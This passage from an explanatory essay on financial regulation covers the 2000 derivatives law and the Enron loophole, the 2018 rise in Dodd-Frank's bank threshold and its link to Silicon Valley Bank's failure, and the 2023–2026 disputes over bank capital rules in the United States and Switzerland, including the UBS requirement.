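In November 1999 the regulators' committee unanimously recommended putting most private financial derivatives beyond the CFTC's reach. Congress largely followed this advice in the Commodity Futures Modernization Act. Members introduced the final text on December 14, 2000, and it became law a week later inside a large spending bill. The Act sorted contracts by what they were based on:

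| Basis of the contract | Examples | Private trading between large or professional parties |
|---|---|---|
| Financial ("excluded") | Interest rates, currencies, share indexes | Allowed, with minimal CFTC oversight |
| Agricultural | Corn, pork bellies | Forbidden unless the CFTC grants an exemption |
| Everything else ("exempt") | Oil, gas, electricity, metals | Allowed, subject mainly to rules against fraud and manipulation |

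The energy exemption in the last row went further than the committee had advised. The committee had recommended exempting only contracts that didn't involve physical goods in limited supply, because a trader can corner the market in oil or gas much more easily than in interest rates. Critics called the exemption the Enron loophole, after the energy company that ran an early electronic market in energy contracts and collapsed in 2001.

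Other electronic markets grew up under the exemption. The largest, IntercontinentalExchange, handled natural gas trading by 2007 on about the same scale as Nymex, the regulated exchange, and the same big traders used both (Jickling 2008, *The Enron Loophole*). The CFTC concluded that October that the two were in effect a single market, which meant it couldn't properly monitor even the half it regulated. In May 2008, as energy prices soared, Congress narrowed the exemption in a farm bill passed over the President's veto, as the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Energy Derivatives* records. Electronic markets now had to follow rules much like an exchange's if the CFTC found that their contracts played a significant part in setting prices. Signs of this included heavy trading and use of the contract's price as a reference in other deals. The new rules didn't cover swaps that two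 parties negotiated directly. The CFTC thought these had little effect on prices and would be costly to monitor, although Jickling pointed out that the same traders probably used them too.

Regulation of financial derivatives came only after the crisis. Their notional value rose from $95 trillion at the end of 2000 to $673 trillion in June 2008, and that year the government rescued the insurer AIG, which had a $79 billion exposure to mortgage-related products through derivatives. The official Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, of which Born was a member, called the 2000 Act a "key turning point in the march toward the financial crisis". In 2010 Congress required standardised derivatives to go through clearing houses, which guarantee payment to both sides. Born had asked about clearing twelve years earlier. The crisis doesn't prove that she would have prevented it, because her questions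 might have led to no rule, or to one that didn't cover AIG. Clinton said in 2010 that his advisers had been wrong about derivatives and that he had been wrong to listen to them.

### Moving the line for banks

When an agency writes a rule, the definition of who must follow it can matter as much as the requirements. The 2010 Dodd-Frank Act automatically placed banks with more than $50 billion in assets under enhanced supervision by the Federal Reserve. These banks had to write living wills, keep enough cash and easily sold assets to survive a rush of withdrawals, and pass yearly stress tests, which estimate their losses in a severe recession. Besides the largest banks, the threshold also covered regional banks, which dominate a few cities or states and had mostly come through the 2008 financial crisis well by sticking to deposits and loans.

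In May 2018 Congress raised the asset threshold at which banks automatically face enhanced regulation to $250 billion. The change exempted banks with $50 billion to $100 billion in assets and let the Fed decide what to require of those with $100 billion to $250 billion. *An Overview of the Dodd-Frank Act and its Evolution* (Lux, Mistry and Sapozhnikov, 2025) reports that 25 of the 38 largest banks got relief.

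The case for the change was respectable. Much of the cost of compliance is fixed. A bank with $60 billion in assets may need nearly as many people to run its stress tests and file its reports as a bank ten times its size, so compliance costs it more per dollar lent. Research that Roberts reviews found that banks under enhanced supervision became safer, with a net benefit to the public, but also lent less to small businesses in poorer areas and in mostly minority areas. Community banks, those with less than $10 billion in assets, also complained about mortgage rules and paperwork. Many had sold themselves to larger banks since 2010, and when a buyer closes a branch, local small-business lending can stay low for years.

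The community banks' case was strong, but it didn't support raising the $50 billion asset threshold, since none of them was close to that size. The 2018 law combined both kinds of relief, so a legislator who wanted to help community banks also had to vote for relief for banks with $200 billion in assets.

### Roberts on who voted for the change

The biggest banks gained the least, although they had the most money and lobbyists. In 2017 the House passed a bill that would also have loosened oversight of banks with more than $250 billion in assets, but Senate Democrats could block it and held out for a narrower one. Fifty Democrats across the two chambers then voted for the narrower bill. Fading public attention doesn't explain those votes very well, because they came during a loud public argument in which Donald Trump promised to dismantle Dodd-Frank and Senator Elizabeth Warren attacked colleagues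 who supported the bill.

Roberts's explanation is local dependence. American banks couldn't credibly threaten to leave the United States in 2008, but a bank can easily leave a city like Buffalo, and a member of the House represents only one district. He expected three kinds of local loss to matter: small banks were disappearing through mergers, regional banks had cut lending to riskier borrowers, and regional banks might sell themselves to a bigger rival that would move the headquarters jobs elsewhere. The threat to sell was doubtful, since no bank above $50 billion had accepted such an offer between 2010 and 2018, so he predicted it would work only where banks also had enough access to lawmakers to make it believable.

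To test this, he measured how much each House district depended on banks of different sizes. For lending, he used the share of the district's deposits held at branches of each group of banks, because small banks tend to lend where they collect deposits. For headquarters jobs, he subtracted an estimate of each bank's branch workers from its total staff and assigned the rest to districts within commuting distance of the head office. He added data on banks' donations and lobbying, then modelled the votes of 191 House Democrats, accounting for their ideology, winning margins and membership of the Congressional Black Caucus, and for their districts' income and population density.

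The model estimates how each factor changes the odds of a yes vote, meaning the chance of a yes divided by the chance of a no:

new odds = old odds × *e*^coefficient

The coefficient for dependence on banks with less than $1 billion in assets was 1.06, which means that each one-standard-deviation increase in dependence multiplies the odds of a yes vote by about 2.9. For a Democrat with a 20 percent chance of voting yes, one such increase would raise that chance to about 42 percent. The estimate is rough, because its standard error of 0.45 is compatible with anything from a 1.2-fold to a 7-fold increase in the odds. Donations made no clear difference to this effect.

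Bank donations made a large difference to the link between headquarters jobs at regional banks and the vote. Where donations were average, more of these jobs had no clear effect (−0.58, well within the margin of error). The coefficient for the interaction between jobs and donations was 1.57, and adding the two gives 0.99. Where donations were one standard deviation above average, the same increase in jobs therefore went with odds about 2.7 times as high. Roberts reads this as a sign that donations got legislators to listen to a threat from banks that they would otherwise have doubted.

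Two individual votes illustrate the pattern. Rick Nolan, who was ideologically near the middle of his party, voted yes. His rural Minnesota district depended more on small banks than all but two other Democratic districts. Terri Sewell of Alabama also voted yes, and Regions Bank was the largest private employer in the Birmingham area. She belonged to the Congressional Black Caucus, whose members were unusually likely to support the bill although most held safe seats and stood on the party's left. Journalists had attributed such votes to donations. Roberts suggests that the members feared poor districts would lose access to credit, and he finds that caucus members from lower-income districts were more likely to vote yes. The sample included only 42 caucus members, so that finding is suggestive at best.

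His interviews with Senate staff suggest the same. One staffer told him that support for the bill was "always more about the economic significance of the bank to the members' geographic area". Lobbyists brought executives from the senator's state, who warned about local growth and jobs. Even a left-wing senator wanted to know whether the home-state bank would qualify.

These are preliminary results from a working paper. Deposits predict lending less well for regional banks than for small ones, some of the donations were made after the vote, and legislators' staff have an obvious reason to mention jobs before money. But the study does explain why the relief stopped at $250 billion, which a simple lobbying explanation can't.

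### What Silicon Valley Bank was spared

Silicon Valley Bank lent to technology start-ups and held their cash. Most of its deposits were above the insurance limit, so customers had a strong reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble. The bank had also bought long-term bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise, and had removed some of its protection against rising rates. On March 8, 2023, it announced that it had sold securities and needed new capital. Depositors withdrew more than $40 billion the next day. Managers expected them to withdraw another $100 billion on March 10, the day California's regulator closed the bank.

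The Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways*, from its April 2023 review of the failure, and its *Evolution of Silicon Valley Bank* give the asset figures. Here they are against both sets of lines:

| When | Assets | 2010 line: $50 billion | 2018 lines: $100 billion and $250 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $71 billion | $21 billion over, so automatically covered | $29 billion under the lower line, so exempt |
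| 2021 | $211 billion | $161 billion over | Between the lines, so the Fed decided |
| Before the failure | $212 billion | $162 billion over | Still $38 billion short of automatic coverage |

Under the old threshold, Silicon Valley Bank would have faced enhanced supervision throughout its fastest growth. Under the new one, a 20-person team of large-bank examiners took over only in the second half of 2021, according to Saphir (2023), in *TIMELINE-Silicon Valley Bank and Fed supervisors*. By then the bank had roughly tripled in size. It also got a long transition period to meet the higher standards, and the new examiners needed time to learn about the bank.

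Silicon Valley Bank escaped the liquidity coverage ratio, which compares a bank's cash and easily sold assets with the money that could flow out in a bad month. *The Biden Administration's Fact Sheet on the Regulation of Large Regional Banks* (bankregblog) explains that before 2019, banks above $50 billion had to meet at least a reduced version. The Federal Reserve calculated that Silicon Valley Bank would have scored about 102 percent on a reduced ratio throughout its last year, just above the pass mark of 100. That test alone therefore wouldn't have revealed a problem, partly because uninsured depositors withdrew more than it allowed for. But Federal Financial Analytics (2023), summarising the review, notes that the pre-2019 rules taken together would have shown significant shortfalls of liquidity and capital.

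### Whether the threshold or the supervisors failed

The Fed's reviewers blamed the bank's managers and directors, supervisors who underestimated the problems and were slow to act on those they found, and the looser approach that the Fed adopted after the 2018 law. They wrote that stricter requirements "may not have prevented the firm's failure" but would probably have made the bank more resilient. Roberts cites the review for the claim that the original Act would probably have averted the failures of 2023, which goes further than the reviewers did.

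Defenders of the 2018 law think even the careful version of the case against it is unfair. The American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa from the Fed* objects to blaming the law for the mistakes of managers and supervisors. The Congressional Research Service's *Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank, and P.L. 115-174* reports a more specific argument, that the ordinary rules for all banks should have caught the risks from interest rates, withdrawals and a narrow customer base. Plenty of evidence supports this argument. Silicon Valley Bank failed its own liquidity tests. Examiners noticed weaknesses in how it managed interest rate risk in 2020, 2021 and 2022 but issued no formal finding on them until November 2022. By the Federal Reserve's count, the bank ended 2022 with 31 supervisory findings still open. This record gives the Fed some reason to blame Congress, but the 2018 law left it free to keep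 strict rules for banks with more than $100 billion in assets.

The defenders are right that supervisors had enough power to act, but the threshold also affected how supervisors behaved. It determined which team examined the bank and which guidelines that team used. The new team started from the good rating the bank had earned as a smaller firm, which made a downgrade harder. Examiners also held back because they didn't want to appear to impose large-bank standards early. An earlier start might have changed that, though nobody can show it would have.

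When the bank failed, officials judged the danger to other banks serious enough to invoke the "systemic risk exception", which let them guarantee the failed bank's uninsured deposits. Since 2018, the law had not automatically treated the bank as systemic.

### Choices for someone drafting a threshold

A fixed dollar threshold is easy to understand, but growth and inflation gradually pull in firms that nobody meant to cover, which gives those firms a fair reason to ask for a change. Indexing the threshold removes that reason. If Congress had raised the $50 billion threshold by 5 percent a year from 2010, it would have reached about $74 billion in 2018. The 2018 law raised it to $250 billion, equivalent to 22 percent a year and far more than it needed to keep up with the economy. Under the indexed threshold, Silicon Valley Bank would have been slightly too small to be covered in 2019 but about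 two and a half times the threshold in 2021. The index should follow prices or national income, because if it follows the industry's own assets, the rule will loosen during a boom.

Fast-growing firms need a separate provision, because a firm can triple in size before a long transition period ends. A drafter could start the preparation period at a lower threshold, or shorten it for firms that grow unusually quickly.

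Size is also only a stand-in for the harm a firm could do. The old liquidity rule applied in full to banks with either $250 billion in assets or $10 billion in foreign exposure, and the 2008 energy law used a test of whether a contract helped to set prices. Activity tests like these can catch a dangerous firm while it is still small. A test based on uninsured deposits would have picked out Silicon Valley Bank, although that is much easier to see now than it was in 2018. But activity tests need better data and leave more to argue about, and firms can redesign a product to fall outside the definition. It seems safest to cover any firm that meets either a size test or an activity test.

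The last choice is whether firms are covered automatically or by an official's decision. Discretion lets a regulator exempt a harmless firm or cover an unusual one, but it also requires someone to single out a company by name and defend the decision. After 2010 a council of regulators used this kind of power to designate four large financial companies that weren't banks, including AIG and MetLife. By the end of 2018 none of the designations was still in force. Kupiec (2023) told the Senate that Congress had never defined "systemic risk", which he thought turned the council into a political tool. A drafter who wants discretion should therefore specify what the official must find before covering a firm.

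The default when the official does nothing matters even more. The 2000 Act set opposite defaults for corn and natural gas. Private trading in corn derivatives was illegal until the CFTC found that an exemption would serve the public interest, so the industry had to make its case. The Act exempted natural gas from the start, and even after the 2008 change the CFTC had to make a finding before it could regulate a market. An agency under the kind of pressure Born faced will often put off a decision, and for gas that delay meant no regulation.

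## Setting how strict the rule is: bank capital in the United States and Switzerland

Once a government has decided which firms a rule covers, it has to decide how much to demand of them. For banks, that mostly means how much capital they must hold. After large banks collapsed in the United States and Switzerland in the spring of 2023, officials in both countries proposed much higher requirements. By early December 2026, the Swiss parliament was close to making UBS hold about $16 billion more core capital, but the Federal Reserve was finishing changes that would instead cut the requirements of the largest American banks by about 5 percent.

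### How a capital requirement adds up

Regulators give each asset a risk weight before they work out how much capital a bank needs. A $100 loan with a risk weight of 65 percent counts as $65, and the total for the whole bank is its risk-weighted assets. For the largest American banks the requirement is then:

required core capital = risk-weighted assets × (4.5% minimum + stress buffer + surcharge)

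The stress buffer depends on the bank's projected losses in the Fed's stress test, and it can't fall below 2.5 percent. The surcharge applies only to global systemically important banks (G-SIBs), which regulators have listed because their failure could endanger the world financial system. The United States has eight of them. A separate leverage ratio compares capital with total assets, ignoring the risk weights in case they are wrong.

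A regulator can raise one part of this requirement while lowering another. Published estimates of "the change in capital" often cover different parts, which explains much of the confusion in the American dispute.

### The 2023 proposal and the 2024 retreat

The Basel Committee, a group of national bank regulators, sets international capital standards that each country has to write into its own rules. Its main response to the 2008 crisis was a set of standards called Basel III, and it agreed on the last part in 2017. American regulators didn't propose a rule to adopt that part until July 27, 2023. By then three American banks with more than $100 billion in assets had failed within a few months, and Scott's *Bank Capital Requirements* explains that the proposal also responded to those failures.

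The regulators estimated that banks with at least $100 billion in assets would need 16 percent more core capital, according to Jones Day's *Federal Banking Agencies Propose Increased Capital Requirements for Large Banks* (2023). Banking Dive reports a 19 percent increase for the biggest banks. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Regulatory Changes to Bank Capital Requirements* (2026) gives 9 percent for the same plan, so comparing figures from different documents is risky.

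Banks objected at once. Before the formal proposal came out, JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, predicted that lending would move to hedge funds and private credit firms, which don't face the same rules. "They're dancing in the streets," he said of those firms, quoted in American Banker's *JPMorgan warns capital rules could take economic toll*. The Financial Services Forum's *Key Takeaways Basel III Endgame Comments* (2025) put the cost to the economy at more than $100 billion a year. The Forum, which represents the largest banks, took its estimates of the effect of higher capital from 13 academic studies, but it chose the studies and calculated the total itself.

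The banks' best technical objection was about double counting, and a regulator ought to listen to that kind of objection whoever raises it. The proposal added a new charge for operational risk, meaning losses from causes such as fraud, lawsuits and computer failures, but the stress test already covered some of those losses. JPMorgan estimated in its *JPM Q3 2023 Earnings Call* (2023) that its stress buffer already included about $15 billion for operational risk, and that the new charge would add about $30 billion even if the bank changed nothing in its business.

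In September 2024 Michael Barr, the Fed's vice chairman for supervision and the main sponsor of the plan, gave a speech outlining a softer version that would raise capital requirements for G-SIBs by 9 percent, less than half the original increase. Fortune's *Fed vice chair slashes proposed capital cushion for JPMorgan, Bank of America* (2024) describes the change as a response to broad objections and threats of legal action. Barr called the new version "an interim step", but the regulators never formally proposed it. He made this retreat before the November election, while President Biden was still in office.

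### The replacement of March 2026

President Trump chose Michelle Bowman to succeed Barr as vice chair for supervision. On March 19, 2026, the Fed's board voted 6–1 to publish three new proposals, according to American Banker's *Basel, G-SIB proposals lower bank capital across the board*. Barr, who had stayed on as a governor, dissented. The first proposal would adopt the remaining Basel rules, the second would recalculate the G-SIB surcharge, and the third would lower requirements for most other banks. The Fed had already loosened the leverage ratio and proposed changes to the stress test.

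Here are the estimates for the largest banks at each step:

| Step | Change in required capital | What the figure includes |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 proposal | +19% | Basel rules |
| September 2024 speech | +9% | Softer Basel rules, before the later changes to the stress test and leverage ratio |
| March 2026 proposals | +1.4% | New Basel rules alone |
| | −2.4% | Basel rules and G-SIB surcharge |
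| | −4.8% | Basel rules, surcharge and stress test |
| | −6.0% | All of these and the leverage ratio, for G-SIBs only |

The 1.4 percent figure comes from Mondaq's *Loosening the Reins*. Fed staff gave the next two at the board meeting (Federal Reserve, *Transcript of Open Board Meeting*, 2026). Barr calculated the last one, which comes to $60 billion, in *Statement on Bank Capital Proposals* (2026). It measures tier 1 capital, which is core capital plus some other securities that can absorb losses. So Bowman could correctly say that her Basel plan slightly raised capital requirements, and Barr that the Fed was cutting them by 6 percent. The change to the surcharge explains most of the difference between the first two figures for 2026. On its own, it lowers the largest banks' core capital requirements by 3.8 percent, or $33 billion.

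Fed staff put the total reduction in tier 1 requirements for all American banks at about $117 billion, a little under 6 percent of the banks' tier 1 capital.

The new Basel rules also cover fewer banks. The 2023 version would have applied to every bank with at least $100 billion in assets, but the 2026 version is compulsory mainly for the top two categories of large bank, according to Mondaq's *Basel III Endgame Evolution*. A bank of Silicon Valley Bank's size would not have to follow it, though after a five-year transition it would still have to subtract some unrealised losses on its bonds from its capital. The Congressional Research Service estimates that this deduction alone raises requirements for large regional banks by 2.6 percent, but that other changes result in a net cut of 5.6 percent.

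### What the two plans would mean for JPMorgan

JPMorgan calculated in 2023 that its required core capital would rise by 25 percent, from $200 billion to $250 billion. According to American Banker's *JPMorgan says bank regulations will add $50 billion in required capital*, the bank already had $242 billion. It was therefore only $8 billion short of the new requirement, but it would have had much less left over for dividends and share buybacks.

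In 2026 the bank gave its estimate as a percentage. Banking Dive reports that JPMorgan expects its requirement to go up by about 4 percent. The new Basel rules would add $130 billion to its risk-weighted assets, which raises the requirement by 6 percent, and the lower surcharge would take about 2 percent off. A rough conversion into dollars goes like this:

- Risk-weighted assets: $130 billion ÷ 6% ≈ $2.2 trillion
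- Required ratio: 4.5% minimum + 2.5% stress buffer + 4.5% surcharge = 11.5%
- Required core capital now: $2.2 trillion × 11.5% ≈ $250 billion
- Increase under the 2026 plan: $250 billion × 4% ≈ $10 billion

The surcharge of 4.5 percent is the level JPMorgan expected in 2023, and a slightly different figure would hardly change the result. A 25 percent increase in today's requirement would exceed $60 billion, so the new plan is about a sixth as demanding for JPMorgan as the old one.

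JPMorgan's capital requirement now seems to be about as high as the figure it warned about in 2023, mainly because the bank has grown; the 2023 plan never took effect. The warning still had some merit, because a growing bank has new income to support its new capital, whereas a stricter rule requires more capital for the same business.

JPMorgan, the biggest American bank, faces an increase in required capital, while the average large bank gets a cut. JPMorgan's stress buffer is already at the 2.5 percent floor, so an easier stress test can't reduce it further. If lobbying power alone had shaped the package, JPMorgan would probably have done better.

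### Would lower requirements increase lending?

In *Capital Rules for the Real Economy*, Bowman (2026) argued that excessive capital requirements make credit scarcer and push business out of regulated banks. Her best example is mortgages. American Banker's *Fed's Bowman says Basel proposal still on track for end of Q1* reports that banks made about 60 percent of American mortgages in 2008 and 35 percent in 2023, and that the share they serviced (collecting payments and handling arrears) fell from 95 to 45 percent. Both new sets of rules would lower banks' cost of servicing mortgages.

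*Courting Crisis*, a critical reply by the Michigan professor Jeremy Kress and two other academics, points out that banks' share of all credit to households and ordinary businesses has been roughly stable since 2000. That share rose between 2011 and 2016, while banks were building up capital under the first Basel III rules. Both sets of figures can be right, since banks could lose mortgages and gain other business. Bowman's figures are much stronger evidence for changing how the rules treat mortgages than for lowering requirements overall.

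Kress and his coauthors would rather regulate the nonbank lenders. That is sensible in principle but hard to do, as the council of regulators that designated four nonbank companies after 2010 found.

They also doubt that banks would lend the extra money. American banks increased both capital and lending between 2009 and 2016, and in the first quarter of 2026 the largest banks bought back a record $33 billion of their own shares. Neither fact is conclusive, because the economy was recovering from a deep recession and lending might have grown even faster under looser rules, and because banks made the 2026 buybacks before most of the new rules were final. But the officials proposing the change ought to have better evidence that it will help borrowers. At the board meeting, Fed staff said they expected total lending to rise, with the new rules favouring safer borrowers.

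Not all the critics' figures are reliable either. Kress and his co-writers put the cut in the largest banks' core capital at nearly $88 billion. Barr says a cut of 3.8 percent is worth $33 billion. At that rate, a cut of 4.8 percent is worth only about $42 billion.

### The dispute over the G-SIB surcharge

Much of the argument inside the Fed was about the surcharge. Part of Bowman's case is hard to dispute, because the 2015 formula uses fixed dollar amounts. Inflation and economic growth therefore raise a bank's surcharge even if the bank is no more important to the economy than before. A fixed asset threshold has the same flaw. Christopher Waller, another governor, pointed out that Bank of America was the world's largest bank in 1930 with $6 billion in assets, which would make it a community bank today. He wants the surcharge formula to adjust for the size of the economy.

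Barr said he could support a principled update. He objected that the proposal went further and loosened the American formula to bring it back into line with a less strict international one, although the two were supposed to measure different things.

Barr and Bowman also disagreed about how the surcharge should treat short-term funding. Banks borrow for very short periods from other financial firms, which can pull out quickly in a panic. When the Fed designed the surcharge, it expected this borrowing to account for 20 percent of the banks' scores, but it has accounted for about 30 percent. Bowman treated the gap as an error in the formula and proposed to bring the share back to 20 percent. Barr thought it showed that the banks relied on risky funding more than the Fed had realised, which would be a reason to leave the formula alone.

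This borrowing rose from about 30 percent to 40 percent of the G-SIBs' risk-weighted assets between 2016 and 2024, but stayed at around 20 percent of their total assets. Fed staff explained that banks had bought a lot of low-risk assets since the pandemic, which increased total assets faster than risk-weighted ones. How fast the lenders would leave in a crisis matters more than either ratio. Vice Chair Philip Jefferson asked about this, and the staff replied that their economic analysis hadn't covered it. He also asked whether the whole package would make bank failures more likely, and they said it could, but only by "an immaterial amount".

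Barr's other main objection was that the Basel part contained more than 20 significant departures from the international standard, all of which loosened it. For example, Basel lets banks use their own models to measure trading risk but sets a minimum based on a standard formula. The American proposal drops the minimum and makes the standard formula a maximum. Barr feared that other countries would follow, in a "race to the bottom". Bowman answered that the biggest departure made the rule stricter, because American banks couldn't use their own models for credit risk at all. Fed staff said the proposal was stricter than Basel overall. The staff's assessment is the better guide to how strict the rule is, because the number of departures doesn't measure their combined effect. Barr's worry still stands, though, because a foreign government can copy the loose parts and leave out the strict ones.

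### Where the American rules stood in December 2026

The Fed had already completed two parts of the package. In November 2025 it loosened the leverage ratio, which cut requirements for the G-SIBs' banking subsidiaries by $219 billion, according to Barr's *Statement on Enhanced Supplementary Leverage Ratio Final Rule* (2025). It finished the stress-test changes on September 30, 2026. On December 1, Bowman told a House committee that she expected to complete the Basel rules before the end of the year (Portfolio, *Lazít a Fed*, 2026).

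Banks broadly supported the package but wanted changes, including to its treatment of credit lines that a bank can cancel at any time, such as the unused part of a credit card limit. Banks currently hold no capital against these lines, and the proposal would count 10 percent of the unused amount when calculating how much capital they need. Banks said they might have to cut customers' limits as a result. The regulators replied that a bank might not cancel the lines in a crisis. Bankers and lawyers no longer expected major changes to the final text.

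The package could still face trouble in court. Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial rules, sued the Fed and Bowman in September over private conversations with banks during the public consultation. The suit relies partly on a report that Bowman told bank leaders to support the plans and stop asking for exceptions (Price and Schroeder, 2026, *Washington nonprofit Better Markets sues Federal Reserve over capital rule overhaul*). If the report is accurate, she was resisting further concessions, but she did so in private, where other people commenting on the rule couldn't respond. In November the Fed asked the judge to dismiss the case as premature because the rules weren't final (Perera, 2026, *Fed Says Better Markets' Capital Rule Bias Suit Is Premature*). Other critics say the proposals conflict with Dodd-Frank. The largest banks must currently calculate their capital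 in two ways and meet the higher requirement, and Barr believes that keeping both calculations ensures that the rules comply with the law.

### Why the Swiss government wants more capital behind UBS's foreign units

The Swiss dispute is about one bank, UBS. When its rival Credit Suisse was close to failing in March 2023, the government arranged for UBS to buy it. Business Day's *Switzerland softens proposed UBS capital rules but keeps key demand* (2026) reports that UBS now has a balance sheet about twice the size of the Swiss economy. Many people in Switzerland doubt that the country could rescue UBS.

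The main proposal concerns the shares that the Swiss parent bank owns in its foreign subsidiaries. Suppose those shares are worth 100, and the parent has paid for them with 45 of core capital and 55 of other funding. If a crisis reduces their value to 40, the parent loses 60. The loss uses up the 45 and another 15 of the capital that protects its business in Switzerland. If the parent had put up 100 of core capital, it could absorb the whole loss, or sell the subsidiary cheaply, without weakening the Swiss bank. Credit Suisse had to write down the value of its foreign subsidiaries during its crisis.

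UBS must currently back its foreign subsidiaries with about 45 percent core capital, and can use AT1 bonds for another 17 percent, according to Moneycab's *Kommission will fast so strenge UBS-Kapitalregeln wie der Bundesrat*. AT1 bonds are debts that a bank can convert into shares or write off in an emergency. The Swiss government wants 100 percent core capital. It has doubts about how well AT1 bonds would work in a crisis.

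| Step | Core capital required for foreign units | Estimated extra core capital for UBS |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 government plan | 100% | Up to $26 billion, including $3 billion from stricter treatment of software and tax assets |
| April 2026 government bill | 100% | About $20 billion, with most of the stricter treatment of software and tax assets dropped |
| September 2026 upper house vote | 90% | About $16 billion |

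### Relocation warnings and concessions

UBS argued that the plan would leave it unable to compete with foreign banks. In April 2026, people familiar with the matter told Reuters that UBS might have to consider moving its headquarters abroad. In September its chairman, Colm Kelleher, publicly acknowledged that the bank could reconsider its Swiss base. Two large investors have urged UBS to leave if the rules pass, according to Swissinfo's *‘Switzerland has spoken’. Will UBS leave?*.

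In April the government gave up its demand that UBS hold full core capital against the value of its software and of deferred tax assets, which are expected future tax savings. UBS would instead write off software over at most three years, as in the European Union. But the government kept its demand for 100 percent backing of the foreign units and warned that it might reconsider the rules on tax assets if parliament weakened that demand too much. It calculated that the reforms would bring UBS's core capital to about 15.5 percent of risk-weighted assets, in line with the bank's international competitors.

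The upper house's economic committee recommended a much weaker alternative that would have let UBS cover half the requirement with AT1 bonds, but the full chamber voted 29 to 16 for 90 percent core capital. Bloomberg's *UBS Vows to Keep Fighting Swiss Capital Push After Vote Defeat* reports that finance minister Karin Keller-Sutter told members that UBS didn't deny having the money, and that the choice was between strengthening the Swiss parent bank and paying shareholders. UBS replied that business groups and most cantons had opposed the government's plan in the public consultation.

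UBS's threat to leave was less credible because leaving could be expensive. Morgan Stanley's analysts estimated that the government could charge UBS an exit tax of up to $10 billion. UBS puts the extra capital requirement at $16 billion, but analysts think it would need only $6 billion to $8 billion more because the parent bank already has more capital than current rules require. UBS made $7.8 billion in profit in 2025 and could build up the capital by keeping some of its earnings. Unlike money paid in exit tax, this capital would still belong to UBS's shareholders.

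More capital has a continuing cost because investors earn a lower return on each dollar they invest in the bank. A JPMorgan analyst estimated that the rule would lower UBS's 2028 return on tangible equity, a common measure of bank profitability, by half a percentage point. UBS might avoid the exit tax by merging with a smaller foreign bank, but it would have to find one willing to give up control of the combined company. A senior UBS employee said the bank would most likely stay and adapt.

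The lower house still has to vote, and its debate is set for December 16, according to the investor news item *UBS Aktie vor dem Showdown am 16. Dezember*. On November 24 its economic committee chose 90 percent over 80 percent by 13 votes to 12, and rejected the government's 100 percent by 17 to 7. If the lower house agrees with the upper house, parliament's work is finished. Otherwise, the two chambers will probably need until spring 2027 to settle their differences. Opponents could then force a referendum, according to AWP's *Nationalratskommission bestätigt bei "Lex UBS" Eigenkapital von 90 Prozent*. Members also disagree about whether to change how UBS values its foreign subsidiaries, which would affect how often it has to make large write-downs.

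### Hsieh on who holds the veto

*Too Big to Fail, Too Hard to Reform?* (Hsieh, 2025), an Oxford doctoral thesis, starts from evidence that places with more concentrated banking sectors adopted stronger reforms after the 2008 crisis to deal with banks that were too big to fail. This suggests that economic importance does not simply make governments timid, because countries dominated by a few huge banks would then have the weakest rules.

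Hsieh's explanation is based on *veto points*, the places in a political system where someone can block or reshape a law. The people who can do this have the most say, and banks need different kinds of influence to win over voters, members of parliament, ministers and civil servants. The thesis uses 43 interviews with policymakers to trace decisions in four settings. In Switzerland, voters can overturn laws in referendums. In Germany, the main pressure for reform came through parliament. In France, ministers and civil servants settled on a compromise, with little effective scrutiny from parliament. At the Financial Stability Board, officials from many countries negotiate international standards. Hsieh concludes that some institutions make governments more responsive when the public wants reform, and that making a technical debate public can help counter the banks' influence.

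The thesis covers two reforms: separating ordinary banking from riskier trading, and planning for the orderly failure of a bank. It doesn't cover the American dispute or explain levels of capital. Because it studies a period when the public was paying close attention, it provides less evidence about periods of low attention. Switzerland's early reforms also didn't save Credit Suisse, which Hsieh takes as a sign that persistent implementation matters as much as the quality of the original reform.

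### What best explains the contrast

Both countries had a recent collapse, so that can't be the whole explanation. A collapse seems to protect a rule mostly where people can see that the rule would have helped. The American banks that failed were regional banks with heavy bond losses and nervous depositors, but the 2023 proposal also demanded much more capital for trading and operational risk at the largest banks. Opponents could reasonably ask what that had to do with Silicon Valley Bank. The requirement to count unrealised losses on bonds, which did address that failure, survived into Bowman's version. In Switzerland, the main proposal addressed a weakness that regulators had seen at Credit Suisse, and the rescue had created an even larger bank.

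Banks' ability to leave doesn't explain why Switzerland's rule is stricter than the American one. UBS could at least consider moving abroad, whereas Culpepper and Reinke found, in studying the 2008 rescues, that the big American banks earn too much at home to leave. The exit tax and the difficulty of arranging a merger help to explain why UBS's warnings didn't stop the bill, but they don't explain why the United States relaxed its rules. American banks threatened instead that lending would shrink or move to other firms, and they could carry out that threat without leaving the country.

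It is too early to say much about referendums, because nobody has called one on the UBS rules and we don't know whether politicians had one in mind when they voted. Hsieh's broader point about who decides fits the evidence better. In the United States, a few appointed regulators write the capital rules, and a new president can choose who leads them. The change from Barr to Bowman explains much of the difference between the 2024 and 2026 plans. It doesn't explain Barr's own retreat, which suggests that the banks' objections and the threat of lawsuits had already weakened the plan before the election.

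Public attention probably helped the Swiss government, although nobody has measured by how much. A dispute about one famous bank is much easier to follow than one about the weights in an American surcharge formula. The best evidence comes from the upper house, where the committee preferred the version that UBS supported but the full chamber rejected it after a public debate. The government also made concessions on software and tax assets, which it could regulate by ordinance without a vote in parliament, while its main demand survived the upper house almost intact. Both facts fit Hsieh's advice to bring technical disputes into the open. But the government may simply have conceded the $3 billion part to protect the $23 billion part.

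UBS's size seems at least as important as any of these explanations. Because the bank is twice the size of the Swiss economy, lawmakers fear both losing it and having to rescue it, and after Credit Suisse collapsed, the fear of a rescue was stronger. American officials can more easily imagine rescuing one of their big banks, so they may worry more that stricter rules would reduce lending.

The contrast between the two countries could still shrink. At the end of 2025, UBS's core capital already covered about 75 percent of the value of its foreign units. Twelve of the 25 members of the lower house's committee wanted to require only 80 percent. If both chambers adopted that figure, UBS would have to increase its coverage only slightly.

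## Setting deadlines that hold

Most regulations have two deadlines. A legislature passes a law in outline and sets a date for an agency to write the detailed rule, which then sets a date for firms to comply. When an agency misses its deadline, firms carry on as before. Firms that expect to miss their own deadline usually ask for more time, often warning that the original date would harm their customers.

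### The rule on bankers' pay

Before 2008, many bankers collected bonuses on deals that looked profitable and kept the money when those deals later failed. In section 956 of the Dodd-Frank Act, Congress told regulators to forbid incentive pay that encourages inappropriate risks at financial institutions with at least $1 billion in assets. *The Third Attempt at Section 956*, by bankregblog, explains that Congress gave regulators nine months, so the rule was due in April 2011. More than fifteen years later, regulators still have not issued a final rule.

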